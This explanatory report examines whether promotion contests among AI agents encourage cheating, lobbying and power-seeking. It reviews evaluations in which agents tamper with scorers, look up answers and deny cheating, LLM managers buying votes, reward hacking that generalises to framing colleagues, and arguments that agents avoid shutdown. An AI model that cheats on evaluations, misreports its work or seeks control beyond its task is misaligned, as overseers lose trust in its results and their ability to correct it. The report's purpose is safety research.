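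*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files that speed up later builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. In a contest between those teams, this would look like sabotage, but the agent may only have been trying to finish its task.

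OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A contest between such models could therefore favour the one that cheated most often, unless the evaluator checked how each model got its result.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much cheating can distort scores. The security company Dreadnode had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts, and the researchers audited every run. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The cheating included searching the internet for published solutions and reading files that contained the answers.

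Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. An agent that can honestly solve 8% of the tasks could appear to solve 40%, and would be promoted over one that honestly solves 30%.

The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the instructions against it became stricter. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more after a warning. Some of the cheating also moved from web searches, which the first warning had specifically prohibited, to probing the test system.

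An evaluator can't rely on asking the winner how it won. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most denied it when asked. The test did not measure whether agents cheat more when a supervisory post is at stake.

### The Hierarchical Game

The experiment closest to lobbying for authority is the Hierarchical Game, in which language models vote for a manager who can punish and reward them. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran it in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Most of these models were well behind the best available at the time.

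Five agents play for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each contributed token returns 0.32 to every agent, including the contributor. If all five agents contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one contributes nothing, it gets 45.6 and the other four get 25.6 each. Every agent therefore has an incentive to keep its tokens while the others contribute.

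The manager can change this incentive. It sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. In each round, it can spend up to 10 of its own tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards, and each token changes the recipient's payoff by 3. An agent keeps 13.6 more tokens by contributing nothing than by contributing everything, so a 5-token punishment, which takes 15 from the agent, is enough to make contributing nothing unprofitable.

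Every five rounds, the agents hold an election. The current manager defends its record, and the candidates make speeches and can send private offers to individual voters. Each agent has one vote, the manager can vote for itself, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Agents can also send public and private messages before they contribute in each round.

The agents compete for real authority and win it by votes. A good record might help a candidate, but the rules do not give the post to the best performer. The game is therefore better evidence about lobbying than about promotion tournaments.

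### Offering deals for votes

The manager normally receives no extra pay. In one experiment, Seyedin and colleagues added a salary of 5 tokens per round in groups where all five agents ran on the same model. The table shows the number of private deal offers per 100 agent-rounds, the length of one full game.

| Model | Deals without a salary | Deals with a salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
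| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Claude and Qwen made deals even when the post had no salary, so the power to punish and reward, or the election itself, was enough to prompt them. Adding a salary led three more models to bargain and more than doubled Qwen's offers. When the manager instead had to pay 3 tokens per round, the models made fewer deals.

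This may be compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that prizes didn't improve models' writing, because the two experiments measured different behaviour. Seyedin and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own earnings, which made the salary part of its task, and gave it a private channel for seeking votes. A prize could lead an agent to campaign for a post without making it work any harder.

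Some of these deals may not have been lobbying. Seyedin and colleagues define a deal as an explicit exchange of votes for rewards. One of their examples from Claude asks for a vote and promises to reward agents that cooperate. But their examples from Qwen and Gemini only propose that both agents contribute more, and don't mention votes or the manager's post. A language model helped classify the messages, and nobody had yet checked its categories against human judgement.

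Even a genuine exchange can be good for the group, as when a candidate offers a policy of rewarding cooperation instead of buying votes with promises to reward its supporters. The agents also often broke their promises. Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward. The voter broke 39% of the deals and the manager broke 33%.

Seyedin and colleagues ran between two and five games per condition and report no margins of error, and the results could vary greatly between runs. Two experiments included the same basic condition, with no manager and no messages. Gemini agents contributed in 96% of agent-rounds in one and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek agents contributed in 64% and 97%. The increases for Grok and DeepSeek, which amount to a few messages per game, could therefore be due to chance.

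### Managers who stay

Once elected, managers rarely lost the post. In groups whose agents all ran the same model, the first manager won all 27 later elections that Seyedin and colleagues counted. In mixed groups, challengers won 4 of 48. If all five agents had run and voted at random, challengers would have won about 80% of the time.

The agents split their votes among several candidates, so the manager could win with only a few. In the mixed groups, all four changes of manager moved the post between Claude and Grok. Seyedin and colleagues interpret this as two models trading power rather than the group finding a better leader.

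But keeping the manager is a failure only if someone else would do better. In the mixed groups with an elected manager, agents contributed in 99–100% of agent-rounds, so voters had little reason to replace the manager. In the single-model groups, every challenger ran on the same model as the manager, so replacing one Qwen agent with another might have changed nothing, even though Qwen groups cooperated poorly. To test whether elections remove bad managers, researchers would have to put a bad manager in charge of a group that includes a better candidate.

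A contest based on results can have more turnover. AGORA's script changed the chair 20 times in 27 runs. A supervisor can still protect its position if it assigns its rivals' tasks or writes the reports the evaluator uses to judge them. Rotation and term limits would reduce the value of these advantages.

### When nobody sees the punishment

Seyedin and colleagues also varied how much agents could see of the manager's decisions. Normally, everyone saw whom the manager had punished, by how much and why. In the hidden version, only the punished agent saw this. In the anonymous version, an agent that lost tokens did not learn who had punished it or why. The researchers measured how often agents contributed much less or more than they had publicly said they would.

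Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never broke a promise when punishment was visible. When it was hidden, Claude broke 0.6% of its promises and Grok 2.6%. When it was anonymous, Claude broke 2.0%, GPT-4o 2.4% and Grok 4.3%. Qwen broke promises at almost the same rate whether punishment was visible (21.4%) or anonymous (21.7%).

These differences are small. Five games contain 500 agent-rounds, so Claude's 2.0% is at most 10 broken promises. Seyedin and colleagues also report that Gemini became less honest when punishment was hidden and that DeepSeek stayed honest throughout, but their list of experiments includes only the other four models, not these two, for this test.

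The results cover how honest all the agents were about their contributions, so they do not show whether managers abuse their power when nobody is watching. A direct test would compare the visible and hidden versions on whom managers punish and whether they favour agents that voted for them.

### Who manages well

The most cooperative agents were not always the best managers. For each model, the table shows how often agents contributed in groups with no manager or messages, and how much agents earned on average above their starting balance in groups of that model where one agent was manager.

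| Model | Contributed without a manager or messages (%) | Earnings with a permanent manager | Earnings with an elected manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100 | 340 | 334 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 279 | 270 |
| Gemini | 96 | 323 | 328 |
| DeepSeek | 64 | 310 | 296 |
| Grok | 16 | 330 | 310 |
| Qwen | 0 | 227 | 230 |

If the most cooperative agent were promoted, GPT-4o would rank ahead of Grok, although Grok's groups earned more. According to Seyedin and colleagues, Claude managed by talking, making deals and warning of punishment; Grok said little and relied on punishment; and GPT-4o rarely used its powers.

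These earnings reflect the workers as much as the manager, because all the agents in a group ran on the same model. Each token the manager spends on a reward also gives the recipient three, so a generous manager can raise the group's earnings without changing how anyone behaves.

Groups with a manager could also exchange messages, which explains much of their apparent improvement. Grok's cooperation was 16% with neither a manager nor messages, 95% with messages alone, and 100% with both. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the rise from 16% to 100% to the manager's power to punish. Qwen's cooperation was 62% with messages alone and between 56% and 76% with both.

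Mixed groups give a fairer comparison because their agents could exchange messages with or without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixtures that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the one that didn't. A manager seems to help most when some agents would otherwise stop contributing.

In another experiment, one model managed four workers of a different model. Qwen workers contributed in 91–95% of rounds under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, more often than in the all-Qwen groups. Their average contribution was 19.0 tokens under Grok, 18.4 under Claude and 13.4 under GPT-4o. Claude workers managed by Qwen contributed in every round but gave only 10.0 tokens, compared with 19.9 under Grok.

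Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the workers determine whether a group cooperates and the manager mainly affects how much it gives. Qwen's improvement under other managers suggests that the manager can also affect whether a group cooperates. The experiment supports the general point that good workers can be mediocre managers, but two games for each pairing are too few to rank the six models exactly.

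### The AI chief executive in Project Vend

Agents can also misjudge who holds a post. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by Claudius, an agent based on Claude. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a chief executive, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius. Seymour set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

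Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the new chief executive. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for that name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the post. The people overseeing the project had to restore Seymour.

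Seymour, the shop's chief executive, was easy to persuade. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour. It attributes Seymour's failings partly to the many blind spots it shared with Claudius.

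Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* later tested the system in their newsroom. One of them, Joanna Stern, wrote in an article republished by the Greek newspaper *To Vima* that a reporter, Katherine Long, gave Claudius forged company papers. They included minutes of an invented board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted the decision after the two discussed it, and everything in the shop became free.

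Seymour depended on Claudius, the agent it supervised, for information about the board, and Claudius had been deceived. Milgrom and Roberts describe this kind of dependence, although Claudius showed no sign of trying to replace Seymour. In both incidents, the lobbyists were people looking for weaknesses. Anthropic and Andon Labs said the model might have lost track of its instructions because its context window had filled up. Anthropic added that the model had fewer safeguards than the public versions.

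Both takeovers worked because the agents treated a claim about who was in charge as if it settled the matter. In a Claude Code agent team, the software fixes which agent is the lead, so forged minutes could not put another agent in charge, though they might still persuade the lead to give bad instructions.

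## How rewarding control trains power-seeking

In the Hierarchical Game, models campaigned for the manager's post after a prompt told them to maximise their earnings. Training on such contests could have a more lasting effect than a prompt, because it changes a model's weights. What the model learns from winning authority in one task could then affect its behaviour in others, including tasks with no contest.

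This training could produce power-seeking, a tendency to gain or keep control beyond what a task needs. The argument combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that control is useful for many different goals, which a theorem supports. The second is that selection makes any behaviour that wins control more common, which simple arithmetic supports. The third is that a model rewarded for gaining control may come to pursue it for its own sake, but the evidence for this is indirect.

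### Why control is useful for many goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the idea that power helps with almost any goal. They describe an agent's environment as a Markov decision process, a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function *R* scores each state by how well it serves a particular goal. The optimal value *V*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from state *s* onwards, with the reward at each step counting *γ* times as much as at the step before, for a *γ* between 0 and 1.

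On their definition, an agent has power if it can achieve a wide range of goals. They measure this by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in state *s* and can't change the reward for being there. The factor in front converts a total into an average per step.

Suppose a worker can reach only one lasting outcome, such as a finished piece of code, while a supervisor can choose among three others. The reward for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1. POWER, the average reward of the best outcome within reach, is then 1/2 for the worker and 3/4 for the supervisor. The supervisor's post is also the better choice for three quarters of reward functions, because each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best and the supervisor can reach three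 of them.

That share doesn't depend on how large the rewards are. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the largest reward goes to one of the supervisor's outcomes.

The theorem uses the same kind of rearrangement. Suppose the lasting outcomes of one choice include a copy of every lasting outcome of another. If a reward function favours the smaller set of outcomes, swapping the rewards of matching outcomes produces a function that favours the larger set. So at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the bound from at least half to at least three quarters for one of the original examples, where the choice is whether to avoid a dead end.

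Shutdown is a dead end of this kind. In Pac-Man, a player killed by a ghost stays on the final screen forever, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

The theorem covers only agents that act perfectly in a finite environment they can fully observe, which no language model does. The result about shutdown applies only to agents that also maximise their long-run average reward and ignore anything temporary. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved it. They also describe an environment in which reaching the state with the most POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

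The theorem's most important limit for a promotion tournament is that it gives every rearrangement equal weight, whereas developers don't choose rewards at random. If a coding agent's only goal is to finish its own piece of code, it does better as a worker, however many other goals would favour supervising. The theorem also requires the supervisor's options to include something comparable to the worker's. This may not hold if promotion takes away an agent's coding tools, because the agent then loses some options while gaining others.

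Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that this may not help much in predicting what particular agents will do. It helps more when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Supervising four coding agents for one batch of work is far from that level of power, but a post that lets its holder remove rivals, rewrite their instructions and score the next contest is closer.

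### Goals that fit the training

Training shapes what an agent pursues, so it may be wrong to start by counting all possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was already the best possible.

Several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

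Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or continue. None of the states it can reach from there occurred in training, so goals that fit the training can rank those states in any order. Suppose the agent would shut down under one such goal. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could visit repeatedly gives another goal that fits the training equally well, but under which the agent would continue. If there are *n* such states, the agent would avoid shutdown under at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals that fit the training. That is at least 75% with three states and 90% with nine.

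The proof assumes that training gives the agent a goal, that every goal consistent with that training is equally likely, and that the agent cares enough about the future. The second assumption is especially doubtful for a language model, which has learned from human writing that some goals are far more common than others.

The idea of fitting goals applies to promotion even without the proof. Suppose the winner of every training contest solved the most tasks, took over the team and led it well. The goals "solve the tasks", "get promoted" and "make the team succeed" would all fit these results. A developer could tell them apart only when they conflict, for example when an agent can get the post without doing the work, or when another agent would supervise better.

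### How selection favours influence

The theorem is about what an agent would choose if it had a goal and planned well, but selection can spread control-seeking behaviour without any planning.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) notes that machine learning tries out huge numbers of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that perform well. A capable policy that seeks influence will perform well on whatever the developer measures, because performing well is how it gains influence. The measure therefore can't distinguish it from a policy that just does the job.

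Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce such policies. They may be common, because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal the developer intended is a narrow target. But training changes a policy gradually, so a model may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

The argument also applies to trial and error by people. Christiano's example is engineers who keep adjusting an automated company to make it perform better. Keeping the instructions and notes of a tournament's winner is the same kind of selection.

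Testing for good behaviour may not solve the problem. If developers give more influence to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to get influence. Christiano expects a test to work only while the people or programs running it understand more than the system they are testing.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) generalises the argument. It treats a model's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that affect what it does. A pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen the pattern. Mallen and Shlegeris predict what a model will be like by combining this pressure with other considerations, such as the patterns the model had before reinforcement learning.

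They identify three broad kinds of motivation that training could select equally strongly. In the five-agent coding contest, each would lead an agent to compete for the post for a different reason:

- A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as reward. It would try to win because winning earns reward.
- A schemer wants something that selection would help it get later. It would try to win because the post, or influence over future models, serves that aim.
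- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives and habits that together score well. It might include careful testing, a liking for high scores and a habit of claiming easy tasks.

The three could behave very differently after the contest. Mallen and Shlegeris expect fitness-seekers to keep following whatever the current selection process favours, and schemers to try to gain long-term power. A kludge's behaviour depends on its parts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about what reward is for, and that the same is true of other goals close to selection. In a model trained on promotion contests, winning the post could be one of those goals.

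The behavioral selection model leaves out some important influences. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, names reflection and deliberation as the most important. A capable AI might think about its own motives and change what it pursues in ways its past rewards would not predict.

### The arithmetic of selection

A small advantage in winning promotion can have a large effect over many rounds. Suppose 1% of the policies in a population seek control, these policies win promotion 1.2 times as often as the rest, and each policy leaves copies in proportion to its wins. The ratio of seekers to non-seekers then starts at 1/99 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. After 25 rounds it has grown about 95-fold, to 0.96, so about 49% of the policies seek control.

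| Rounds | Share of policies that seek control |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.9% |
| 15 | 13.5% |
| 20 | 27.9% |
| 25 | 49.1% |
| 30 | 70.6% |

A developer who looked only at the first ten rounds might see little to worry about. The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If each round multiplied the odds by 1.05, the share after 25 rounds would be only 3.3%. Checks can also reverse the trend. If an audit removed a fifth of the control-seekers in each round but no other policies, each round would multiply the odds by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the share would fall to about 0.4%. But control-seekers that can hide from the audit would keep their full advantage.

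No one has measured the 1% or the 1.2 for AI agents. The logic applies to ordinary training, though, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show. They derive an equation for how training changes the average level of any trait in a model's outputs, and it turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in trait = covariance of *ω* and *s* + average of *ω* × Δ*s*

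Here *s* is how strongly an output shows the trait, and *ω* is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If outputs that show the trait tend to become more likely, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads. The last term covers changes in a given output's trait score. It is zero for traits that depend only on the text, since the same text always gets the same score. In the illustration, the covariance is the rise in the control-seekers' share, which is 0.2 percentage points in the first round and 4.5 points when the share is 50%.

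Training can change how common a trait is even when the reward does not target it. Soubki and colleagues first tested this in a simple simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, rewarding only response quality. An unrewarded trait became more common when it was correlated with high quality and less common when it was correlated with poor quality. Training could not produce the trait if no response showed it to begin with.

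They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer. Only correct answers earned reward, but the share of suggestions that were right varied between runs. The equation closely tracked how much the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training. Control-seeking could spread in the same way if it correlated with winning, even if the developer rewarded only good code. It could decline if agents that seek control neglect their work.

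### Training in which promotion raises reward

A developer could train a model on promotion as follows:

1. Five copies of the model attempt the same 20 programming tasks. They can read one another's messages and review one another's code.
2. A script counts the solved tasks and puts the top scorer in charge of the next batch.
3. A program calculates a reward for each copy's attempt, and promotion raises the winner's reward in some way.
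4. Training makes the behaviour in high-reward attempts more likely. This includes everything the winner did, such as its code, its reviews of rivals and any reasoning about how to get the post.
5. The next contest starts with the updated model.

At first, writing better code may be the best way to win. As the copies improve, their scores become closer, and a harsh review or an easy task can decide the contest more often. Any habit of trying to take charge then has more chances to be rewarded.

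Mallen and Shlegeris describe how a means could turn into an end. Suppose a model seeks reward only because that serves some other goal. If training never puts the two in conflict, the model never uses the mechanism that would make it stop seeking reward, and that mechanism may gradually disappear. Similarly, a model that first sought promotion to get good code written might keep seeking it even when someone else could do the job better. This is a hypothesis, and the tournament's results alone would not show whether it had happened.

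### Three ways to reward the winner

The most direct design rewards an agent for winning the post. Suppose each attempt's reward is the fraction of tasks it solved, plus a bonus of 0.5 for the winner, and training reinforces an attempt according to how far its reward is above the group's average. The table shows that difference for agents that solved 15, 14, 13, 12 and 11 tasks, under this design and three others. It leaves out the further scaling that some training methods apply.

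| Agent | Coding score alone | Bonus of 0.5 for the post | Team's later score credited to the winner | Team's later score minus the usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.66 | +0.14 |
| B | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.09 | +0.04 |
| C | 0 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| D | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| E | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.11 |

With coding scores alone, training reinforces B's attempt because it was above average. Adding the bonus makes training discourage the same attempt, because B narrowly lost. Most of the training signal now depends on who won. A gets the bonus even if it won by breaking B's code or the team does badly under A afterwards.

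A developer could instead credit the winner with what its team later achieves. This seems safer because the reward depends on how well the winner supervises, but it still rewards gaining control even if the winner supervises poorly. If the team solves 70% of the next batch and only A gets the credit, holding the post earns A 0.70. A poor supervisor whose team solved 40% would still earn 0.40, while the losers get nothing.

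Subtracting the usual result from the supervisor's reward largely fixes this. If comparable teams solve 65% of tasks under other supervisors, A gains 0.05 when its team solves 70% and loses 0.25 when it solves 40%. An agent then benefits from the post only if it supervises better than other agents usually do. The developer needs enough runs to estimate the usual result, and the supervisor must not be able to choose easier tasks or influence the scoring. The Conductor's training also rewarded team results, but it did not reward gaining the post.

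Training only on winners' transcripts uses no explicit reward. The developer discards the losing attempts and trains the model to imitate the rest, so it learns from everything the winners wrote, including any cheating and anything else they did to get the post. In Dreadnode's audit of cybersecurity tasks, more than a third of the passing transcripts would have contained cheating.

Even minor cheating could matter. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating became more willing to cheat when doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight. A developer could filter out transcripts with obvious sabotage, but can't easily filter out bad motives, because two agents can write the same correct code, one to finish the task and the other to win the promotion.

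### Does learned cheating spread?

No known experiment has trained AI agents with promotion as the reward. The models in the Hierarchical Game had fixed weights, and those in *Moloch's Bargain* learned to please an audience but gained no authority. Researchers have to use results from training that rewarded something else to infer whether control-seeking would spread beyond the contest.

The closest parallel is reward hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to reward hack in the company's real training environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. The models had first learned about the hacks from their prompts or from specially written documents, then discovered while training on coding tasks that the hacks earned reward.

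A team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and got weaker results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, such as letting a program exit with a success code before the tests ran. When the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most training set-ups.

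Some of the models then behaved badly in other situations. In two runs where it knew the hacks only from documents, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had overall misalignment scores of 12.8% and 10.0%. Most of the increase came from a test of whether a model would frame a colleague, which it did in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in the other. Framing a colleague is similar to sabotaging a rival, so this result is particularly relevant to promotion contests.

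The effect was inconsistent, though. The two GPT-OSS models did not learn to hack from documents alone. When training combined documents with prompts, the larger one became significantly less misaligned. The small Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misalignment when researchers trained it the same way without loopholes, so its increase is less certain. In two of the four models, the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning.

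Golechha and colleagues found that penalizing models for moving too far from the original model led them to hack while their written reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. A model trained on promotion might likewise seek the post without mentioning it in its reasoning, which would make control-seeking harder to detect.

Models can also find such loopholes without being told about them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested four kinds, including one in which models evaluated themselves, and found that models often learned to exploit the loopholes. A promoted agent that scored the next training contest would have a similar opportunity.

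### Tests of power-seeking in trained models

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, found that models' power-seeking rose and then fell during training, which suggests that reinforcement learning does not always encourage it. They used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues published in 2025. Its 76 tasks test whether a model's answers show reasoning linked to aims such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

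The researchers tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training. In the last stage, the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
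| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the first and last of these versions, the model stopped producing such reasoning on 13 tasks and started on 3. The drop is statistically reliable, but the exact rates are uncertain. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 88% of answers from the final model but on only 55% at the peak. Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens. If the model learned to reason at greater length, the limit might have cut off more of the later answers and lowered the measured rate.

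The fall is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning produces power-seeking whatever it rewards. It does not show that rewarding control would be safe, because control doesn't help solve maths problems. The selection argument predicts that power-seeking will increase only when control-seeking is correlated with reward, as it would be in training on promotion.

Current models also rarely seek power unprompted when they have real tools. *SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) made frontier models administrators of a simulated Linux system and looked for behaviour such as acquiring resources, increasing their own autonomy or protecting themselves from termination. After correcting for judging errors, it estimated rates between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. The test detected power-seeking whenever the prompt explicitly asked for it, so an insensitive test is unlikely to explain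 the low rates. The models gamed the task's specification or resisted changes to their goals more often than they sought power.

Selection can act on even a low rate of control-seeking. In the illustration, control-seekers started at 1%, which is within the range that Azarm and Wei found. But they measured how often a model behaves this way, not the share of policies that persistently pursue control, so their figure can't be used directly in the calculation.

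### Does reward become the goal?

An important objection is that models don't necessarily want what training rewards. Turner argued this in 2022 in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward changes a model by strengthening the computations that led to the reward. A robot rewarded for picking up litter might learn to grab litter whenever it sees some, without wanting reward. Similarly, a model rewarded for promotion might learn to check its code carefully whenever it is being ranked, without wanting to be in charge.

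The objection shows that rewarding control doesn't necessarily produce a desire for it, but the selection argument doesn't depend on such a desire. A habit of taking over whenever a team has no clear leader could do harm even if nothing in the model represents control as a goal. The objection does suggest that the habit might stay limited to certain contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model that cared about reward hacking when it was coding but behaved well in conversation.

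There is also evidence that training can make a model follow what it believes earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied several versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which an automated grader rewarded one coding style, while the user or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If both copies wrote in the style they believed the grader rewarded, the model was following the grader rather than the people.

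Later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, while their response to other authorities changed much less. In one honesty test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool. Its beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more in the late version than in earlier ones.

Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to reward hack. On one coding style, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. These models followed a grader's preferences and did not seek authority over other agents. But a model that follows graders would have a reason to seek promotion if it believed that a grader rewarded it, even if its training had never included a promotion contest.

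### Most agents do not learn from promotion

Another objection, which is largely right, is that the whole argument depends on training, while most agents in use today have fixed weights and do not learn from promotions.

The objection is weaker if a developer keeps the winner's instructions or notes, or uses its transcripts to train the next model. Learning can then happen long after the contest and in a different model. Companies that train models to lead teams of agents are also more likely than ordinary users to run contests during training, because they already run many attempts and compare the results.

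### Can alignment training undo it?

A developer could reward promotion and then train the model not to misuse power. Some alignment training affects behaviour in situations very different from its examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reported that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This suggests that teaching a model why unnecessary control is harmful would be more useful than training it to decline supervisory posts in a few contests.

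Such results are not guaranteed. In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. According to Højmark and colleagues, reward-seeking in particular may be hard to remove because a reward-seeking model can behave exactly like an aligned one while a grader is watching. Training against bad behaviour may then only teach the model what the grader currently rewards.

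Mallen and Shlegeris point out that companies also test models before release and change the training when they dislike the results, so both the reward and the tests influence which motives a model ends up with. A model that openly grabs control may earn more reward in training but fail the company's tests. Like the audit in the arithmetic above, the tests work only on control-seeking they can detect.

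The order of training may matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 simple agents to find objects in mazes. Most learned to find one object, such as a red cross, and then a second, such as a black ring. The researchers then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first.

The agents' preferences formed a mostly consistent ranking of all the objects, which predicted about 90% of the choices that Brown and Young had held back for testing. What the agents had learned to value in the first stage still affected their choices after the second. When both targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second target.

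These agents are far simpler than language models, and their second stage of training taught them a new target without discouraging the old one. But if language models behave similarly, a developer who first rewards promotion and later trains for good supervision might not remove what the first stage taught. The later training could even strengthen it, because both stages would reward an agent for being in charge.

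## Other ways to choose and limit a supervisor

A promotion tournament can pick an agent that supervises badly, encourage sabotage or lobbying, and produce power-seeking if its results feed into training. A developer who worries about what promotion would teach a model can choose a supervisor another way or change what the role brings. None of these alternatives prevents all four failures, and each gives up something that a tournament provides.

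### What a tournament does well

A tournament chooses a supervisor by counting solved tasks, so the developer doesn't have to know beforehand which agent is the most able or have a way to judge supervisory talent. In AGORA, the script moved the chair from a weak planner to a strong web agent without using any information about their models. A tournament can also change the supervisor after an upgrade. If the developer gives agent D a better model, D can win the next contest, whereas a supervisor named in a settings file stays in charge until someone edits the file.

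How useful this is depends on whether the work and the post need similar skills. *The Peter Principle Revisited* (Rajguru, Churchill and Graham, 2025) simulates a firm with 100,000 workers on five levels. Each worker has technical, management, compliance and soft skills, which each level weights differently. A worker who scores 0.9 on technical skill, 0.3 on management and 0.5 on soft skills has a performance of 0.86 at the bottom level, where technical skill counts for 90% and soft skills for 10%. If the next job is half technical and 30% management, performance falls to 0.64. If the job changes gradually and is still 80% technical, performance falls only to 0.80.

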